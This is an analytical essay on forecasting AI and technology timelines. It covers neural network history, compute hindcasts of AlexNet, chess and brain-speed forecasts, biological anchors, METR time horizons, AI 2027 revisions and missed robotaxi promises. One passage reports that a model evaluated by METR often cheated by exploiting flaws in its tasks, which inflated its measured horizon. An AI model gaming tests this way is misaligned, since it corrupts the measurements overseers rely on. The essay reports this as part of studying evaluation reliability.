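Two of the three main American neural network groups had given up before the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which is usually said to have ended the research, according to Olazaran's interviews for his earlier thesis. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had devised a learning rule with his student Marcian Hoff in 1960, said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. By about 1966 he had turned to antennas, and engineers later used his rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty and switched to robots. Rosenblatt carried on with little money until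 he died in 1971. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the usual account took hold because symbolic AI had by then become the established approach and controlled money and authority.

Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped. He told Olazaran that a large machine "would have been pointless", because the means to build it did not exist. Researchers still attribute the later delays to a lack of methods, which was Widrow's problem, or a lack of hardware, which Yovits thought was Rosenblatt's.

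### The return and the lean years

The missing method was backpropagation. The network's units output a smoothly varying number instead of 0 or 1, so a small change in any weight changes the final error by a small amount that a computer can calculate. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error, and works backwards from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

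David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986. They presented it as a generalisation of Widrow and Hoff's rule, and a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, had worked out the underlying calculation in 1970, so the idea was within reach long before people used it. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the method, thinks limited computing power was one reason for the delay. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), he explains that earlier researchers used units with only two output values because these needed only additions, and multiplications were too slow. Smooth units became practical in the late 1980s, when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps a second. If he is right, slow hardware delayed the use of backpropagation, though faster hardware could not have produced the idea by itself.

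LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and built a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect pen strokes wherever they appear. By the late 1990s his team's system was reading between 10 and 20 percent of American cheques. If arrival means first commercial use, this kind of network had arrived by the mid-1990s.

Most machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks at about the same time, and the neglect lasted more than a decade. LeCun blames shortages of data, computing power and software. Large sets of examples existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. A typical workstation managed about 10 million operations a second, so training even a simple network to read characters could take weeks. Researchers also had to write their own software, which their institutions were often reluctant to share. Around 2003, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua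 Bengio set out to revive the field with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

Neural networks did not fully succeed until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Hinton's laboratory, trained a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. He entered it in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs were scored by how often the right label was missing from their five best guesses, and AlexNet cut that rate from 25 to 16 percent. Within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using such networks. In the rest of this section, "arrival" means this first convincing demonstration on photographs.

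### The case for computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Neural networks fit the pattern, since AlexNet's 2012 design would have been familiar to LeCun's colleagues in 1989. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory also trained convolutional networks on graphics cards before AlexNet, used the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" in his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022).

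Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that neural networks were held back for decades by a lack of suitable hardware. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need an enormous number of similar multiplications, which ordinary processors did largely one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, did many at once, which in Hooker's view is why neural networks eventually succeeded.

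The history of Bell Labs' neural network chips supports Hooker's argument. In the early 1990s one of them ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstation. It came close to commercial use, but the engineers dropped it for software on ordinary programmable chips. LeCun concludes that exotic hardware is hard to bring to market and that raw speed matters less than how the whole system performs. The chip also stored numbers with too little precision for training. An analyst who went by the chip's operations per second would have thought computers were ready for large networks much earlier than they were.

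### The case for ideas

Deep networks also failed for reasons that a faster computer would not have fixed. In the 1980s, researchers used the sigmoid, a smooth unit whose slope is at most one quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the unit's slope at every layer, so after ten layers the signal can shrink to about a millionth of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. The weights can make this better or worse. If a typical layer halves or doubles the signals that pass through it, ten layers shrink or grow them about a thousandfold.

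Researchers didn't have good remedies until around 2010. They chose the starting weights so that signals kept roughly the same size from layer to layer. They replaced the sigmoid with a unit that outputs positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise, so its slope is exactly 1 when active. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't simply memorise its examples. A programmer could have written any of these in a few lines of code in 1990.

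Better ideas would have helped even on the computers of 1989. On a reconstruction of its original data, LeCun's digit reader from that year gets about 4.1 percent of test images wrong. Modern training methods cut that to 1.6 percent without enlarging the network. Training takes almost four times as long, which would have been about 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. Using seven times as much data without the new methods cuts the error rate only to 2.7 percent.

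Better methods also reduce how much computing a result requires. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. If computing power at a given price grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50 percent a year, close to the rate for transistors, hardware progress alone would take ln 44 / 0.5, or between seven and eight years, to provide the same gain.

### Training AlexNet in earlier years

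A hindcast can show how much of the delay could have been avoided if the ideas had come earlier. Processing one photograph with AlexNet takes about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions. Running the backward pass and updating the weights roughly triples that. Krizhevsky's program went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The table's speeds for the 1990s are those LeCun gives for workstations. The speeds for 2000 come from *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), which describes an experiment from 2000 that linked ordinary PC processors to train large neural networks. The cluster cost $150,913 and ran at 163 billion operations a second, or about a billion per processor. The 2012 speed is an estimate for AlexNet's two graphics cards, based on its five to six days of training. The 2005 figure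 is the least reliable and is an interpolation between the speeds of a single processor in 2000 and the two cards in 2012.

| Year | Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet | With the methods of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Workstation | 2 million | 7,400 years | 170 years |
| 1995 | Workstation | 10 million | 1,500 years | 34 years |
| 2000 | One PC processor | 1 billion | 15 years | 4 months |
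| 2000 | $151,000 cluster | 163 billion | 33 days | 18 hours |
| 2005 | Affordable PC (interpolated) | 18 billion | 10 months | 1 week |
| 2012 | Two gaming graphics cards | 1 trillion | 5 days | 3 hours |

In 1990, no idea that anyone has had since would have made up for the lack of computing power. Even with the methods of 2019, a researcher would have needed 170 workstations for a year. In a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a computer engineer similarly argued that building neural hardware twenty years earlier would have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon.

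By 2000, a laboratory with a six-figure grant could in principle have trained AlexNet in about a month. In practice it would have taken longer, because the processors would have spent much of their time exchanging results for a network with 60 million weights. Even at a tenth of the speed, training would have taken 11 months, or about a week with the later methods.

Large companies had enough computing power well before 2012 too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that two language models published in June 2007 used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, both more than AlexNet. They ran on 400 and 1,500 processors. Neither was a neural network; both counted short runs of words, an approach that speech researchers then thought they might never abandon. So someone was willing to pay for more computing than AlexNet used, but used it for another method.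 An image network that Schmidhuber's laboratory published in 2011 used only 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, about an eighteenth of AlexNet's total.

The photographs were harder to get. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a network with 60 million weights quickly memorises a small collection such as PASCAL VOC, a standard test with about 10,000 images. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, first released in 2009. Nobody could have assembled such a collection cheaply in 1990, before people put photographs on the web and researchers could hire thousands of strangers online to label them.

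### Could anyone have known the threshold?

Suppose that an analyst in 1990 had known the figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and asked when one researcher could do that many in a week. This takes about 780 billion operations a second, 390,000 times the speed of the 1990 workstation. At 50 percent growth a year, the crossover formula gives ln 390,000 / 0.5, or about 26 years, which puts the date at 2016. The timing error is −4 years. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a standard deviation of about seven years for a forecast like this, if the analyst had 15 years of data and the yearly shocks were independent.

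Nobody had that figure, so an analyst would have had to guess it, perhaps by scaling up the digit reader. It had learned from 7,291 images of 256 pixels with about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. A colour photograph at AlexNet's resolution contains about 590 times as many numbers, and ImageNet had about 165 times as many images. Multiplying by both gives 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is 75 times too few, but the resulting forecast of 2007 would have been only five years early.

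But the guess still uses the size of ImageNet, which nobody could have known in 1990. Someone who thought that 10,000 photographs were enough, as many researchers did for years afterwards, would have got a date of about 1998, a timing error of +14 years. The network would have memorised its examples and failed, which would probably have convinced people that the approach did not work. Hans Moravec and some other forecasters avoided this problem by basing their thresholds on the estimated speed of the brain.

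The choice of curve mattered as much as the threshold. Workstations became about five times faster between 1990 and 1995, or 32 percent a year. An analyst who extended that rate with the correct threshold would have forecast 2030, which was 18 years too late, because researchers moved to cheap PCs and then to graphics cards. Both improved faster than workstations, and no chart in 1990 included graphics cards that could do general arithmetic.

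The cost curve for computing was most useful for ruling out early dates. The computer in the 1958 demonstration did about 12,000 operations a second and would have taken more than a million years to train AlexNet. Even an analyst who underestimated the computation required by a factor of a thousand could have told the Navy that a machine able to recognise objects in photographs was decades away, whatever Rosenblatt discovered. The curve therefore explains most of the delay up to about 2000, but not why people took up or abandoned backpropagation when they did.

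Computing power alone doesn't explain the twelve years between the cluster and AlexNet. For the first nine, the labelled photographs used to train AlexNet did not exist. In the last three, researchers found better starting weights, units and training methods, while the price of a suitable computer fell from the size of a research grant to the price of two graphics cards. Cheaper computing probably sped up those discoveries, because researchers can try many more ideas when training a network takes days instead of months. But nobody could have predicted from computing costs that someone would label a million photographs, or in which year.

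## Dating AI by trends in computing power and test results

An analyst in 1990 could have extended the cost curve for computing but had no sound way to choose the threshold at which computers could recognise photographs. AI forecasters have had the same problem since the 1950s. Like forecasts for solar panels and batteries, theirs need a rate of improvement, a threshold and an allowance for error, whatever measure they plot. In this section, "arrival" means the first demonstration that an AI system has a stated capability.

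### Chess, where the threshold was a number

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a conference that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He and Allen Newell published the talk in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The timing error is +30 years and the ratio of waits is 4, the same as for AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones.

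Simon and Newell based their forecast on the expectation that programs would play well by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the few moves worth considering, and not on a trend in computing power. Most of the progress instead came from examining more positions. A program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM computer in 1957 examined about 2,400 positions in eight minutes, or five a second. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million a second, an increase of about 25 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, their speed doubles only five times in a decade. An analyst who had somehow known the speed required would have forecast the mid-1990s assuming a doubling every 18 months, and about 2008 assuming one every two years.

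By the early 1980s an analyst could estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the best human chess players. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his chess machine, Belle, play one another while looking different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra ply (a move by one player) added a little over 200 rating points on average and took roughly six times as much computing. Belle reached master level, about 2,200 points, in 1983, and the best human players had never been rated much above 2,800. Closing the 600-point gap would take three more plies, or 216 times the speed. If speed doubled every two years, a machine would reach that speed in 1998 or 1999.

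This was partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. The gains in Thompson's experiment shrank from more than 300 points per ply at shallow depths to about 120 at the greatest, and at 120 points per ply the same calculation gives 2009. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, so the simple average had understated the speed required. But its designers used special chess chips, and the speed of the best machines doubled about every 16 months instead of every 24.

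In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from chess ratings rather than computing power. He forecast that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998 because machines were gaining about 45 rating points a year. The choice of starting machine changes the projected date by only two years. HiTech had about 2,400 points in 1988, which gives 1997, and Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, had about 2,550 a year later, which gives 1995.

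Chess was unusually easy to forecast because machines and people had ratings on the same scale, the best human rating hardly moved, and the rating measured exactly what was being forecast, winning games. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", but Deep Blue could only play chess. The curve predicted the date of the match well, though it gave no information about when machines would be intelligent in other ways.

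### Computers as fast as a brain

General intelligence has no rating whose trend can be extended, so the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated computing speed as a threshold. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought engineers understood best. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its speed at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Extending the trend in the price of computing, he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

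The 1998 forecast of hardware prices was very accurate 27 years later, although an instruction of 1998 is not quite the same unit as an operation on a graphics card. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second for $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money.

The computing power needed to match the brain was much less certain than the growth trend. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough. If computing power doubles every 18 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes 20 years. Moravec's figure also covers only the computing needed to run a mind. Training takes far more, as it did for AlexNet, and nobody can tell from the speed of a brain how much training a machine needs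 before it can do what a person does.

### Biological anchors

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra defined transformative AI as having an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological quantities as possible answers. One was the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds). Another was the computing done by all nervous systems in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on neural networks of about the brain's size.

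She then forecast how many operations a developer could afford. She assumed that the cost of hardware would halve about every two and a half years and that budgets would double every two years after 2025. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The probability that AI had arrived by a given year was roughly the probability that a developer could afford the required computing by then. Her median estimate was about 2050.

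Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, criticized the threshold in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a machine would use computing differently from a brain, so there was no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year computers got a 20-watt power supply. The computing needed depends on what researchers know, which nobody can determine in advance. He also noted that 2050 was thirty years away, and recalled an old joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years out. Moore found that speech researchers similarly kept putting their forecasts ten years out.

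Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly as a soft upper limit on how long AI would take to arrive. He thought it would be surprising if people still could not build it once they could run as much trial and error as evolution had, though he did not think AI had to arrive that way. This answers part of the objection, since a limit can be useful even if the true requirement is far lower. It does not justify the 2050 median, which came from the weights Cotra put on her anchors.

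The growth rates turned out to matter as much as the threshold. Cotra's assumptions imply that the effective computing power a developer can afford doubles about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, it would take about 43 years to get from her lowest anchor, 10²⁴, to her highest, 10⁴¹. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the requirement about threefold a year. Together these make 3.7 or 3.8 doublings a year, which would cross the same gap in about 15 years.

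An analyst in 2020 could have suspected that the assumed rates were too low. The computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 15 or 16 months, much faster than the two to three years Cotra assumed, although the figure came from a single task.

In August 2022, Cotra revised her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold and now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough. Her date had moved ten years earlier in two years, so it no longer fitted the joke that AI is always thirty years away.

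### How METR measures a time horizon

Since 2025 most trend forecasts have used a measure of what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses well over a hundred self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security that a program can mark right or wrong. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

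METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the fitted chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If *β* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent has a one-hour horizon at 80 percent, so the choice of success rate changes the headline number a great deal.

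The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of tasks of around that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because the testers had no background on the task and someone who knows the project would be quicker.

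METR then plots models' time horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential, which gives a doubling time. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Many people now use four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to the original plot, which showed seven months.

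The doubling time has held up well when others have reanalysed the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is equal to five months of growth at a four-month doubling time, or eight months at a seven-month one. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

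Equal multiples of task length do not always add equal difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models were moving through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress look faster in those years. This can't explain why the doubling time was even shorter in 2025, when the best models were past that range.

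Forecasts a few months ahead have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when the longest was a little over two. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra published forecasts for the year. Within weeks she thought they were much too conservative, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

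### From a horizon to a date

With a doubling time *D* in place of a yearly rate, the crossover formula gives the wait until the horizon reaches a target as

*T* = *D* × log₂(target / current)

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI can replace a software engineer once it can complete tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours), and another thinks it must complete tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). The second threshold is 50 times the first, or 5.6 doublings. Their forecast dates would differ by only 3.3 years if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and by 1.9 years if it doubles every four. If solar panels got 10 percent cheaper every year, a fiftyfold disagreement about the price they must reach would put the forecast dates 37 years apart.

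The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used this acceleration in part of its modelling.

| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4 months at first, then faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week's work) | February 2027 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
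| 167 hours (a month's work) | April 2028 | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | mid-2030 | September 2028 | early 2028 |
| Any length | never | never | September 2029 |

The last row assumes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Doublings of 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on add up to less than 40 months, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The choice of threshold then hardly affects the forecast, which depends on the 10 percent figure. METR tested a similar curve, a hyperbola, on models released up to March 2025, and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. The doublings have sped up since then, but a few years of data cannot show whether that will continue.

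If yearly shocks are independent, Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives the 2,000-hour date a standard deviation of about 1.3 years with a doubling time of four months, and two years with a doubling time of seven months. They derived the formula from prices, so it is only a rough guide to test results. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the current value.

METR has warned since May 2026, when it added its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and it had few that were long enough.

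When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that exploited flaws in a task. R&D World reported that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR's usual rule counts those attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

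The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by 18 to 32 months. The choice of scoring rule for a single model therefore affects the date nearly as much as the choice between a week's work and a year's work as the target.

METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, which should help with the 16-hour limit.

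### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks instead of relying on a single set of tasks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model by finding the values that best explain all the scores together, so a model can get a rating without being run on every test. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 and 150 to GPT-5.

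The best rating rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis of September 2026. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months.

The index shows well whether progress is speeding up, because one odd test has little effect on it. On its own it is a poor guide to dates, because no score corresponds to an automated engineer or scientist. Chess analysts knew what rating a machine had to reach, since the human champion was rated on the same scale. A forecaster using the index needs a separate measure of usefulness and an estimate of how it rises with each point.

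### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast built on these trends. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, by the end of that year. The forecast drew on METR's horizons and on a model of how much automated coding would speed up further research.

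The scenario made many checkable predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. These paces correspond to ratios of actual to predicted wait of about 1.5 and 1.3. Among the videophone forecasts, Molnar's had a ratio of 1.3 and Roberts's 1.4, so an error of this size is small by historical standards.

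The score was 58 to 66 percent when the predictions were grouped by category, but treating each one separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were scoring their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, though their conclusion that reality was behind their scenario did not flatter them. The score mostly covers things such as test results and spending, and can't yet cover the events of 2027.

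The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has also revised its dates several times. Some of the dates below are for an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The others are for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers working without AI.

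| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Coding automated | Early 2027 |
| About the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo's model | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

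AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. By August the group had moved most of its weight from time horizons to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. One reason was that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be long enough. This is Yudkowsky's objection applied to task length. Uplift has a more natural threshold, because at some speed-up human engineers no longer add anything.

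The November change came from outside the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate compares progress on the Capabilities Index since October 2025 with progress in the period from March 2024, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

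Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
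|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each point on the Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic reports automating | Late 2027 |
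| The speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The dates lie within about a year and a half of one another, but most of the evidence behind them comes from one company, so they could all be wrong together, as the forecasts for the six energy technologies were in Meng's study. Before METR published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. If the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, the August model was much less wrong than it seemed. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

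The revisions are evidence of how wide the error band should be, whichever date is right. In eleven months, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about four years away for an automated coder to about one year away for the harder milestone. A range set in late 2025 from those swings would have included both 2027 and the early 2030s.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She presents this date as what the trend implies if it continues, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. In 2020, her median for a less demanding milestone was thirty years away.

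When AI speeds up AI research, the rate *D* depends on the level it is meant to predict. A small error in the estimated strength of this feedback then compounds, as in the last column of the horizon table. Solar panels and batteries did not make their own prices fall faster in this way, so AI forecasts may have larger errors than cost curves have had historically.

### Trends in tests and trends in work

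When a trend is steep, choosing the wrong threshold changes the forecast date only a little. Steepness doesn't reduce the error from tracking the wrong quantity, though, and in November 2026 several people produced evidence that the quantity being tracked might be the wrong one.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by test results with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the tests implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

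If that gap stayed constant, it would amount to another wrong threshold and delay the date by 20 months, since a factor of 33 is five doublings at four months each. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the test trend did, and a difference in rate causes a much larger timing error. Growing from 12 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.6 doublings. That is two and a half years at four months per doubling, but more than seven and a half at twelve months, however fast the test results improve.

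His evidence covers only a few months, and he discusses several objections himself. Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be well ahead of the other two. Staff may also give AI some impossible tasks. If one request in five is impossible, no model can have an 80 percent horizon of any length, and the internal figure would partly depend on what people ask for. Impossible requests would not explain the slow growth as easily, unless people ask for harder things as models improve, which they probably do.

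Other tests support his view of the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its own index. In METR's new suite, models had to design evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

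Developers can train models by trial and error wherever a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most tests can be checked the same way. Extending the trend in test results is a reasonable way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. A superhuman AI researcher also has to judge which questions are worth asking, and no published trend for that skill is long enough to extend with much confidence. Forecasters can use the coding trend to date such a researcher only if models' judgement improves about as fast as their coding.

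## Dating AI by its bottlenecks

A forecaster who looks for bottlenecks would treat judgement as the slowest part of an automated researcher to develop, and would base the researcher's arrival date on when AI will have it. Self-driving cars are a recent test of this reasoning, because they depend on AI and companies gave dates for them that have passed.

### Dates for the driverless car

In August 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have high volumes of cars with no steering wheel or pedals ready for ride-hailing (FOX 2 Detroit, *Ford says it will have fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). In November 2017 General Motors told investors it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities in 2019 (The Star, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*, 2017). In March 2018 Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced a deal to add up to 20,000 Jaguars to the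 driverless fleet of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, over two years starting in 2020. It said the cars could provide a million trips a day. A year later Elon Musk said he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*).

In the table, arrival means a service of the promised size.

| Company | Made | Promise | Due | Late 2026 | Error in years |
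|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2016 | Driverless taxis in high volumes | 2021 | No service | At least +5 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in several dense cities | 2019 | Closed its taxi company in 2024 | Never arrived |
| Waymo | 2018 | Up to a million trips a day | 2022 | Over half a million trips a week | At least +4 |
| Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 | At least +6 |

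General Motors' forecast looks better if any company's service counts, since Waymo was carrying passengers in three large cities by the end of 2024. By that measure, the forecast was five years too early, and the actual wait was 3.5 times the predicted one.

An analyst in 2018 could have doubted the Jaguar figure without knowing anything about the software. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time to recharge. Waymo now provides about 7 percent of those million daily trips.

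### A pessimist's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also scores 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he found that none had come true, on time or late. He presents the list as a reminder of the hype, so it isn't a fair sample of forecasts. He also counts a car as self-driving only if no remote worker ever helps it, a stricter test than most passengers would apply.

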